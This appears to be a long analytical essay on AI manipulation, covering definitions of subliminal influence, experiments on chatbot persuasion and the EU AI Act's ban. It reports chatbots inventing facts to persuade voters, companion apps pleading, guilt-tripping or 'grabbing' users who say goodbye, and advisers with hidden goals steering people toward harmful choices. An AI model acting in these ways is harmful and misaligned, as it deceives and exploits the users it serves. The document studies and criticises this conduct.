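| Chatbot that says it is hurt | No | Often | Only if the user is taken in | Yes | For some users | Yes, if the guilt is misplaced | Yes |

The flashed word is the only case in which people don't notice the stimulus, and even then, some accounts would not count it as manipulation. If a thirsty person chooses iced tea over water because of a hidden brand name, it is hard to say what mistake they have made, since either drink would quench their thirst. People can probably also resist the flash, since Verwijmeren and colleagues found a weaker effect among people they had warned.

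Sunstein discusses several of the other cases, including shops that use music and colours to present their products in a particular way. He accepts that much familiar behaviour is manipulative in his sense, though often harmless. He does not count default options as manipulative, so long as officials hide nothing, because every system needs some default and people tend to opt out of the ones they strongly dislike. For graphic warnings, he would ask what people understand after seeing the picture. If smokers come away with a more accurate idea of the danger, the picture has probably helped them deliberate. If they don't, it may be manipulative but still justified by the lives it saves.

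Klenk's verdict on the cigarette packet depends on why the government chose the picture. Officials were trying to reveal a reason not to smoke if they chose it because it shows what smoking does to a lung, but not if they would have printed a picture of a spider had that worked better.

The reordered search results are the clearest case involving a visible message. Users can read every headline, but they mistakenly take the order as a sign of relevance or quality and can't easily discover the mistake. How much such reordering changes votes is a separate empirical question. Under Sunstein's test, a defender could argue that users reflected enough because they might still deliberate at length about the articles they read, but they would be reflecting on a selection that someone had skewed without their knowledge.

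Bermúdez and colleagues specifically include messages that a system has refined through repeated testing, because users tend not to know about the testing. This seems strict when the message is a true argument that gives voters a good reason, but true statements can also mislead. In one of Sunstein's examples, officials warn people that their chance of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change their behaviour. If the risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, the warning is accurate, but it will probably alarm people much more than those figures would. Sunstein regards this as mildly manipulative. Automated testing selects for effect, so it could easily favour the "triple" wording even if nobody at the campaign understood why it worked better.

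The idea of bypassing deliberation doesn't help much with the false argument. The user notices the argument, knows that the chatbot is trying to persuade, and can think about it for as long as they like. If not knowing that the statistic is invented counted as not knowing how the influence works, every successful lie would be a subliminal technique. Noggle's account gives a much simpler explanation of what is wrong, which is that the user now believes something false. The more persuasive chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were also less accurate, so false claims may be the most common problem. A law that deals only with bypassing would need a separate rule against deception to cover them.

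The chatbot's claim to be hurt resembles both the example of Janice's father and Sunstein's remark about his book. The user can see the plea and guess its purpose, so the influence may not be hidden. Franklin and colleagues accept that guilt trips can be manipulative without being hidden, but they consider hiddenness a good proxy for manipulation in most cases. The setting also matters. Sunstein argues that people expect some manipulation from advertisers and political campaigns, but that someone who studied psychology to steer their friends would violate the nature of friendship. A company that presents its chatbot as a friend invites users to judge it by the stricter standard of friendship.

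### Does the broad definition cover all persuasion?

In the table, there is no case that the broad definition of Bermúdez and colleagues clearly leaves out. The main objection to it is that this would be true of almost any list of examples. The argument runs as follows:

1. All persuasion works partly through mental processes that people are not aware of.
2. So whenever someone tries to persuade a person, that person is likely to be unaware of some part of how the influence works or what effect it has.
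3. Under the broad definition, being unaware of the attempt, the method or the effect is enough to make a technique subliminal.
4. So almost all persuasion is subliminal.
5. A definition that covers almost all persuasion can't tell lawmakers which kinds to prohibit.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Sunstein writes that people often don't fully know where their choices come from, and Bermúdez and colleagues themselves say that people constantly form beliefs without meaning to or noticing. The third premise restates the definition.

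The second premise is easier to attack, because it depends on how much people need to know to count as aware. A smoker who sees a diseased lung on a packet knows roughly why it is there and how it is supposed to work. If rough knowledge is enough, the smoker is aware of both the attempt and the method, as are the audiences of most advertisements and speeches. This argument helps much less with effects, because few people can tell how much a friend's cheerful tone contributed to their decision, or whether they would have bought the same toothpaste without the advertisement. Since the definition requires only one kind of unawareness, the effects clause alone makes it extremely broad.

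Bermúdez and colleagues anticipate this objection and give three replies. First, many AI systems, such as those that manage energy use or run factories, don't engage with people's decisions. Second, a "technique" is a procedure that predictably leaves people unaware, so a system that does this only occasionally and by chance doesn't count. They expect this to exclude most translation and face-recognition systems. Third, the draft Act prohibited only those subliminal techniques that materially distort behaviour in ways that cause harm or are reasonably likely to.

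The point about factories is true but does not answer an objection about persuasion. Requiring a technique to be systematic excludes accidents, but professional persuasion is systematic almost by definition. An advertising agency that has learned which music makes people nostalgic can use it with predictable results, and most viewers don't know how it works. If anything, the requirement makes skilled persuaders more likely to be covered than clumsy ones.

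That leaves the law relying almost entirely on distortion and harm to separate acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. The reply is a good defence of the law as a whole, since a ban that applies only to harmful distortion doesn't prohibit ordinary advertising, but not of the definition, which now only identifies systems that need a closer look. A broad first step can still be useful, just as a doctor may reasonably use a test that gives many false alarms if a more accurate one follows. But the more accurate test has to exist, and companies have to pay for checks on many systems that turn out to be harmless.

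The second step also raises some of the same problems. Under the EU consumer law that Bermúdez and colleagues draw on, material distortion means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently than they would have. They propose extending this from informed decisions to autonomous ones, meaning those that people make in line with their own values and beliefs. But whether an influence has impaired that ability is very close to the original question of whether it has bypassed deliberation. Franklin and colleagues' definition is openly circular, because they define an informed decision partly as one free of manipulation, while the draft they were commenting on prohibited manipulative techniques that impair informed decisions.

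Harm is more clearly separate, and investigators can often observe it, as when an exhausted driver crashes or someone loses their savings. But Bermúdez and colleagues concede that the idea of mental harm is still underdeveloped in law, psychology and philosophy. If a chatbot makes someone lonelier or more dependent, a regulator will have to decide how much of that counts as harm before it can use the test to exclude anything.

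Sunstein's definition avoids overbreadth differently. He saw that a test based simply on whether an influence engages reflection would cover too much of daily life, so he added the word "sufficiently". Because this limit is part of the definition, it doesn't depend on proof of harm, but it gives an investigator much less guidance.

### What an investigator could measure

Self-reports and forced guesses are flawed, but they let an investigator test whether people notice a stimulus. The test requires no value judgement until someone has to decide what proportion of viewers must miss the message for it to count as subliminal.

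Awareness of influence is harder to measure, but possible. Researchers can ask users whether they thought anyone was trying to change their minds, and how. To check awareness of effects, they need a randomised experiment. In an invented example, 1,000 people read about a tax proposal, and half of them also talk to a chatbot that favours it. Afterwards, average support for the tax is eight points higher on a 100-point scale among those who talked to the chatbot. They estimate that the conversation moved them two points on average, so as a group they missed about three quarters of the effect. But the experiment cannot show which of them were wrong, because nobody knows what any one person would have thought without the conversation. Bermúdez and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to develop measures for each part of their definition.

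A similar experiment could test whether people can resist an influence. The researchers would tell one group everything about the method, ask them to disregard it, then measure how much of the effect remained. If none did, the influence would be resistible, at least for people who had been given a good explanation. If half remained, the result would be harder to interpret, because some people may have been unable to resist while others may have decided that the message made a good point.

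An investigator needs a standard of good reasoning to show that an influence exploits a weakness. Trusting the first search result, for example, is sensible when search engines are honest and becomes a weakness only when someone takes advantage of it. Noggle's account needs a similar standard. An investigator can check whether a statistic is false, but no experiment can establish how guilty a person ought to feel about closing an app.

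Researchers could apply Sunstein's test by measuring how long people thought, whether they can state the main arguments on each side, and how well they understand the facts. He recommends testing representative groups, since people react differently to the same message. None of these measurements shows how much reflection is sufficient. Sunstein admits that his definition would not be easy to write into civil or criminal law, and that a restriction on manipulation in political speech would probably be too vague and too broad.

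Klenk's test requires less information about users than the others, because the company holds most of the evidence. An investigator could read the instructions given to a chatbot, learn what its developers rewarded in training, and check whether anyone considered the quality of its arguments as well as their effect. Franklin and colleagues suggest a way to assess an AI system's intent without assuming that it thinks like a person. To count as intending an outcome, the system must have had other actions available, been able to recognise the outcome, predicted that its action would cause it, and benefited from it, for example through a higher reward in training. Company records could show that an influence was careless but not that it was wrong, since much of what parents do is also careless influence in this sense.

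Lawmakers can act without a general definition. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), Sunstein argues for recognising a moral right against manipulation, but warns that a general legal right could be vague and overbroad. He thinks lawmakers should probably start by prohibiting particular practices, the most egregious first. For instance, a rule could forbid companion chatbots from claiming to be hurt when users say goodbye. Nobody would have to define deliberation to write or enforce such a rule, and investigators could look for violations by reading the conversations.

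## How AI systems persuade, and whether people deliberate when they do

In most persuasion experiments, AI systems argue by giving facts and answering objections, and people remain free to disagree. This can move opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and part of the change can last for weeks, whereas subliminal words have at best nudged people towards one drink over another for a few minutes. Other experiments test systems that put emotional pressure on users or covertly steer them towards an option. These systems are closer to what people usually mean by bypassing deliberation, but it is often unclear whether the pressure or the secrecy makes them work.

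### Open argument

To find out why some conversations persuade better than others, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. The second-best instruction beat simply telling it to "Be as persuasive as you can" by only 1.4 points. Human campaigners use moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws on people's personal experiences. Both did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

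The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use information, and fewer than ten otherwise. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the study's conditions. But the researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, so some other feature of fact-heavy answers, such as sounding knowledgeable, may explain part of the effect.

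A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by about 3 points more. Between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

Training a small model to persuade can make it as effective as a much larger one. The researchers trained a second model on past conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most, then used it to choose from at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching or beating the effect of an earlier version of GPT-4o. The selection took no account of whether a reply gave the listener a good reason, so it is a clear example of what Klenk calls careless influence.

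*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could sway voters during real election campaigns. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, some 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

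Stated votes in the US changed a little too. After talking to the Harris chatbot, people were 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her, and the Trump chatbot increased stated support for him by 1.4 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one point, and that about a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later. The comparison favors the chatbots because the participants had agreed to take part and gave the chatbot their attention, whereas a campaign would first have to persuade voters to talk to its chatbot.

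Lin and colleagues also told some chatbots not to use facts or evidence. In Poland, this cut the persuasive effect by 78%, according to Science in Poland. In Canada, it reduced the gain in stated votes for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, from 7.2 points to 2.5, but made no significant difference to the gain for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney.

### When the facts are false

Chatbots were less persuasive without facts, which suggests that people do weigh what a chatbot tells them. If chatbots persuaded people mostly through politeness or apparent confidence, removing the evidence should have made little difference. On this view, a chatbot's open argument persuades through deliberation, much as a well-informed friend's argument does.

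Another possible explanation is that people are impressed by how many facts a chatbot has and conclude, without weighing them, that a side with so much evidence must be right. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some people strong evidence and others an equal number of weak or irrelevant facts. If people are deliberating, they should find the strong evidence much more convincing.

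Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to such a test when they told one large Llama model to use made-up information. It was about as persuasive as the same model told to use real information. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* sums up the research by saying that AIs are "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying". But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so both groups heard mostly the same mixture of true and false claims, and the comparison can't show much about how people respond to lies.

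Even people who deliberate carefully can reach the wrong conclusion from false premises. In the Hackenburg conversations, 81% of the claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were rated accurate when it was instructed to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one of the experiments. Waldron reports that David Rand, a senior author of both election studies, suspects that a chatbot pushed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up.

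In the US experiment, one chatbot told a voter that Harris supported Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance, but she had dropped that policy by 2024. A voter who cared about health care could have thought hard about this claim and still based their choice on false information. Participants in the fact-heavy conversations had no realistic chance of checking everything, because they received 25 claims in nine minutes, or about one every 20 seconds.

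Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, points out that the democratic ideal of letting the better argument win works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Accurate claims don't always meet this condition. Rand notes that an argument built entirely on them can "still mislead by omission", and telling a chatbot to promote one candidate encourages such omissions.

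Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. This is the most powerful form of AI persuasion that anyone has measured well, and its most obvious fault is its inaccuracy.

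### Arguments tailored to one person

Many people worry more about AI persuading through personalisation than through facts. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) describe a possible "manipulation machine" that would infer people's personalities from what they read and write advertisements to exploit their vulnerabilities, without human help. If it worked well, it would automate the kind of targeting used in the make-up advertisements matched to viewers' personalities.

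The most widely reported evidence for personalisation is weaker than it first appeared. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of winning agreement than a human opponent without it. This means that when one was more persuasive than the other, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time, not that GPT-4 persuaded 81% of people.

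The original article also stated that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it. In September 2026 the researchers withdrew this claim because they had made a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that personal information raised the odds of agreement by 49%, with a margin of error from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. With only about 150 people in each of the two groups, the experiment could not establish whether personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

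Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants and found that personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. They tried several methods, including giving the model each person's own explanation of their opinion. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, they found no clear advantage for interactive messages either.

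Some experiments have found larger gains from matching messages to a person's psychological profile, so the effect may depend on what information a system has about the person. Demographic facts reveal little about any individual. A companion chatbot that has talked to someone every night for a year would have far more information, and a survey experiment lasting a few minutes can't reproduce that history.

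### Emotional pressure

Makers of companion chatbots earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertisements, so most of them benefit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot, and then said it was leaving.

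At five of the six apps, the chatbots tried to keep the user from leaving in 37.4% of their replies to a farewell. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or would miss something, and others implied that the chatbot would suffer if the user left. A few described the chatbot physically holding the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Flourish, a mental wellbeing app, produced no such replies, so companion chatbots don't have to behave this way. Software wrote the user's side of every conversation, although the abstract calls these "real farewells".

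To test whether the messages work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a polite farewell or one of five messages taken from the apps. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
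| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm and says no | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The abstract reports that such messages increased engagement by up to 14 times. The strongest one kept people in the conversation for about 80 seconds longer, and they sent a little over three more messages in that time. It worked by arousing curiosity. Some of the other messages made people angry enough to answer back. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed.

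The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye. In three quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, apparently to avoid offending the chatbot, and one offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". The messages delayed these users but mostly didn't change their decision to leave, so the conversations are only weak evidence that people can't resist such appeals.

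The experiment doesn't show what happens to someone who is attached to a companion, though. The participants had used theirs for only fifteen minutes, which is probably too short for guilt to build up. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity message worked equally well after five minutes and fifteen. De Freitas and colleagues accept that appeals to guilt might be more effective in much longer or more intimate relationships.

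In the last experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges. They rated all five messages as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The clingy and coercive messages also made them more inclined to give up the app and criticise it to others, but the curiosity message did not. A company that cares about its reputation might therefore drop the clingy and coercive messages but keep the curiosity message, which holds users longest.

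Flattery is a gentler kind of pressure. Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, which can reward chatbots for praising users or agreeing with them. De Freitas and colleagues warn that flattery might distort people's beliefs in the long run. An experiment in which AI advisers had hidden objectives provides some indirect evidence on whether warm words change decisions.

### Steering that people may not notice

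In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people made-up dilemmas about money or emotions. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product with more features than the person needed. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three AI advisers, and rated them again. The first adviser tried to help, the second had secret instructions to promote a harmful option, and the third had the same instructions plus a set of psychological tactics.

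In the financial dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in about 61% of cases after talking to the second adviser and 28% after talking to the helpful one. The abstract gives 62% and 36%, so the gap is between 26 and 33 percentage points. In the emotional dilemmas, the figures were 42% and 13%. Nobody measured whether the changes lasted.

The psychological tactics barely increased the number of harmful switches. The third adviser relied heavily on tactics that make people feel good, such as charm and what the researchers call pleasure induction, which alone appeared in 46% of its messages about emotional dilemmas. These tactics differ slightly from flattery, but if pleasant words were persuasive in themselves, the third adviser should have done more harm than the second.

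Most of the harm seems to have come from trust. People expect an adviser to be on their side, and someone with no reason for suspicion may sensibly accept a recommendation without checking it. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by following the adviser. They might have been more careful with their own savings. But the researchers screened out people with mental or physical health conditions that could make them vulnerable to distress, and some of those people might have been easier to influence.

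Google DeepMind ran a much larger experiment with real money and a newer model, its own Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was explicitly told to manipulate them. Others talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but was told not to deceive them or make anything up. The rest read cards that also favoured one side.

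The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate contained at least one, compared with 8.8% from the model given no such instruction. Both models changed opinions more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Manipulation was somewhat more effective in the other two areas. In finance, the manipulative model was better at strengthening people's existing views, though not at reversing them. In health, only the manipulative model reversed more opinions than the cards, and the other model did worse than the cards at strengthening views.

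Some of the cues may have backfired. People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move in the model's direction, while those who saw the model malign a group or cast doubt on their surroundings were more likely to. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

The experiment also measured actions, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to support a cause or pay for a trial of a supplement. In the finance study, both versions of the model made people more likely to put extra money into their chosen investment. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, so a test in one country is a poor guide to another. Developers have since released stronger models, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models are generally more persuasive, so newer systems may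 well have larger effects.

A writing assistant can influence people's opinions without giving them advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side as they wrote. The assistant changed what people wrote, as judged by 500 independent readers, and the opinions they expressed in a survey afterwards.

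This kind of influence is harder to classify than an argument. The writers could read and reject every suggestion, but they were trying to finish a post, not deciding whom to believe. Once they accepted a sentence, it became part of their own case. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which studied how such an assistant changes the way people form ideas, points out that even an assistant meant to be neutral has to choose which examples and arguments to offer. Ordinary assistants therefore do, to some degree, what the deliberately biased ones in these experiments did in an extreme form.

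Search engines and voice assistants also choose what people see or hear. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* calls the effect of a single spoken or displayed answer "a powerful new form of influence", and one of its experiments tested a voice assistant on 1,138 eligible US voters. Someone who asks an assistant about a candidate hears one answer, whereas someone who uses a search engine sees a list and can read further down it. The participants came from an online pool of paid workers, and 64% had a university degree, so the size of the effect among voters in general is uncertain. Outside the experiment, voters would also hear about the candidates from many other sources.

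### Whether people noticed, and whether labels help

Most participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment did not suspect their adviser. Between 76% and 87% of those with a manipulative adviser called it helpful, not far below the figures for the honest one. The researchers didn't ask about hidden motives, but some people mentioned signs of influence anyway. In the financial dilemmas, 13% did so with the manipulative adviser that didn't use psychological tactics, and 29% with the one that did. In the emotional dilemmas, the figures were 8% and 10%. These percentages are minimums, since others may have had doubts they didn't mention. The tactics seem to have made people more suspicious of the adviser without making it more effective.

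The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o served advertisements during a conversation. The share of people who said the model had influenced them was 13% higher with advertisements than without. Some users evidently notice commercial influence, though they may not know how, or how much, it affected them.

It is less clear what people knew in the election experiments. A press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), states that participants were aware the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the supplement to Lin and colleagues, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental" and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They explained in a debriefing afterwards that the AI had been instructed to persuade. Many participants must have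 guessed, since the chatbot kept praising one candidate. Still, the researchers had misdescribed the chatbot's purpose, so the American experiment is a less pure case of open argument than it looks.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does not seem to protect them much. Participants in both election studies knew they were talking to an AI, and the chatbots still changed their opinions. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, about three quarters of the people who faced GPT-4 recognised it as an AI. Across all the debates, people who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of agreeing more with that opponent than people who thought they faced a human. The researchers note that people may find it easier to concede a point to a machine, or may have guessed that an opponent was an AI because it argued so well, so the result doesn't prove that an AI label makes arguments more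 convincing.

Waldron describes another experiment in which an AI's arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought the arguments came from a human expert. The arguments, rather than the authority of AI, seem to have persuaded people. If so, a label that identifies the speaker doesn't address the main cause of the persuasion.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives a simpler example. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They knew the answer came from an algorithm. When it disagreed with theirs, they changed their answer about 33% of the time.

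A warning about an AI system's purpose might work better than a label saying that it is AI. Verwijmeren and colleagues found that warning people about flashed brand names weakened their effect, and a user who knows that an adviser earns a commission can discount its advice. But none of the chatbot experiments described here randomly assigned people to receive a warning about a hidden aim. Vargiu and Nai recommend disclosing both that a user is talking to an AI and what its developers trained it to do, though the second disclosure is untested.

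### Does an AI need subliminal cues?

In 2026 the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, who runs Replication Index, criticised a set of ethical guidelines for AI negotiation agents. The guidelines warned that such agents could exploit unconscious priming, and cited Bargh's 1996 paper in support. Schimmack thinks subliminal influence by AI is the wrong thing to worry about, because the evidence for subliminal influence is weak and an AI would not need it, since ordinary persuasion works better.

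Schimmack's example is the idea that "Apple is cool". Customers understand this message, and some knowingly pay more for Apple products because of it. Similarly, a negotiation agent could learn which arguments appeal to a person, stress some facts and leave out others, create urgency, flatter, or build trust. Schimmack accepts that there is an ethical problem, but he thinks it lies in personalised persuasion that people are aware of.

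The experiments clearly support him on the size of the effects. A short conversation with a chatbot can change political opinions for weeks, whereas hidden words have at most a small, short-lived effect on choices such as which drink to take. A company that wanted to influence people would therefore have little reason to choose hidden words over a chatbot.

The experiments give less support to Schimmack's account of how AI persuades. Personalisation has added very little so far. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion in Google DeepMind's experiment, and psychological tactics did not make Sabour's AI adviser more harmful. Giving people many factual claims, some of them false, has worked best. Schimmack mentions choosing which facts to stress, but not inventing them.

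He also assumes that people who can see a message are aware of how it is meant to persuade them. This is true of the Apple slogan, since everyone knows that Apple wants to sell computers. It is only partly true of an adviser with a secret objective, or a writing assistant that favours one side of a debate. Users see every word and may think about it carefully, but they don't know what the system is for. Bermúdez and colleagues would call this subliminal under their broad definition, and they are right that something important is hidden.

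In a negotiation, a buyer who knows that the seller is using software to argue for a high price can discount its arguments. He has no reason to do so if he thinks the software is meant to help him, even if he can clearly read what it writes.

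## The European Union's ban on subliminal and manipulative AI

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause serious harm. The rule is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It could apply to a word flashed too briefly to notice, an AI adviser with a secret objective or a companion chatbot that pleads with its users to stay. But many such systems do no serious harm, and harm is hardest to show for the subliminal techniques the ban was first written to stop.

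### From an inaudible sound to the final text

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the ban in 2021. Its version, as Grady quotes it, covered only AI systems that used "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. In briefings on the proposal, the Commission gave the hypothetical example of an inaudible sound that keeps a truck driver on the road too long.

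The harm in this example is serious, since an exhausted driver can kill people, but it is less plausible that the sound would cause it. Subliminal effects seem to fade so quickly that the sound would have to play repeatedly, and it might work only on a driver who already meant to keep driving.

Margrethe Vestager, who spoke for the Commission on the proposal, warned that an AI toy might use subliminal techniques to get a child to do something dangerous. Grady objected that toy companies had no obvious reason to want this, and that Article 5(1)(b) of the draft already outlawed exploiting children's vulnerability. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) fit his second point. They illustrate Article 5(1)(b) with a toy that offers children praise and digital rewards, which they can see and hear, for climbing furniture or handling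 sharp objects.

The wording changed a good deal before the law passed in 2024:

| | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Draft by the member states' governments, 2022 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Must there be an aim to distort behaviour? | Yes | No, the effect is enough | No, the effect is enough |
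| Meaning of "materially distort" | Not given | Not given | Appreciably impair the ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide differently |
| Kind of harm | Physical or psychological | Physical or psychological | Any, if significant |
| Who might suffer it | That person or another | That person or another | That person, another person or a group |

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments led the ban to cover manipulative and deceptive techniques, as well as harm to groups. Parliament also added financial and economic harm. A chatbot that manipulates people into handing over their savings could therefore violate the final version, though it probably would not have violated the first. The article became narrower in other ways. The 2021 text set no minimum level of harm, whereas the final one requires significant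 harm and an appreciable loss of the ability to decide.

### The four conditions

A system breaks the article only if all of these are true:

1. Someone places the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group.
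4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act does not define any of the three techniques, so companies and regulators rely on the Guidelines. These are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission published the Guidelines on 4 February 2025. heise online's *AI Act in practice* reported that the Commission had approved the text but would formally adopt it only after translating it into every official EU language. The Commission adopted it in July. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which summarises the adopted version, gives the same conditions for this ban as the February text.

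In the February text, the European Commission also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum treats this as a fifth condition. The Commission adds that regulators should interpret all the prohibitions in Article 5 narrowly, because violating them interferes the most with other people's freedom and leads to the highest fines.

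The first condition is usually easy to meet. It applies to providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and to deployers, who use them professionally. In the truck example, the company that sold the sound system and the haulage firm that installed it could both be liable.

### What counts as subliminal

The Commission's explanation of "subliminal" closely resembles the broad definition that Bermúdez and colleagues proposed in 2023. Under the Guidelines, a subliminal technique must be able to influence people while they remain unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions and opinions. Bermúdez and colleagues list the same three kinds of unawareness in the same order, and in both texts any one of them is enough. Where the paper has "value- and belief-formation", the Commission writes "value- and opinion-formation". The similarity is unlikely to be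 a coincidence, though the Commission does not cite the paper in that passage.

One important difference is that Bermúdez and colleagues require a subliminal technique to aim at influencing behaviour, while the Commission requires it to be capable of doing so. The Commission's definition therefore covers unintended influence but excludes techniques that cannot work. In terms of the two-threshold model, a stimulus too weak to affect anybody is not subliminal.

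The Commission then gives seven examples, and five of them depend on things people don't notice:

- images or text flashed during a video
- quiet or masked sounds
- faint physical sensations
- "subvisual and subaudible cueing"
- images hidden inside other images

The other two are misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people miss another, and "temporal manipulation", which alters users' sense of time and makes them impatient or dependent. The list does not include reordered search results or messages refined through repeated testing, although Bermúdez and colleagues broadened the definition to cover such influence.

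The Commission's definition covers a great deal of modern persuasion, but its examples are mostly techniques like Vicary's and Key's, which have the weakest evidence behind them.

The example of subvisual and subaudible cueing is worse because it contradicts the definition. The Commission describes these stimuli as "entirely undetectable by the human senses under normal conditions". A sound that the senses cannot detect is below the objective threshold as well as the subjective one, so it cannot influence anyone and fails the Commission's requirement. The Commission may have meant only that people don't consciously detect the stimuli, since it mentions images that flash too quickly for that. In that case, the example adds nothing to the earlier ones about flashed images and quiet sounds.

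The Commission also considers future technology, including virtual reality, devices that connect computers to the brain, and "dream-hacking". It imagines a game controlled by a headset that reads brain activity, in which an AI system secretly trains the player's brain to reveal private information, such as bank details. Experiments with words on a screen can't show whether such a device would work. Because the ban is written partly for technology that doesn't exist yet, it goes beyond the evidence, but the requirement of likely harm should keep regulators from using it prematurely.

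### Manipulative and deceptive techniques

The added techniques bring the article much closer to what chatbots are known to do. The European Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed or objectively aimed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. They typically exploit a person's biases, psychological weaknesses or situation. Examples include background sounds that make users anxious and messages tailored to an individual's personal data.

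The influence does not have to be hidden. Recital 29 keeps the 2022 draft's reference to techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, so the article can cover someone who knows that a chatbot is using their feelings to influence them but gives in anyway.

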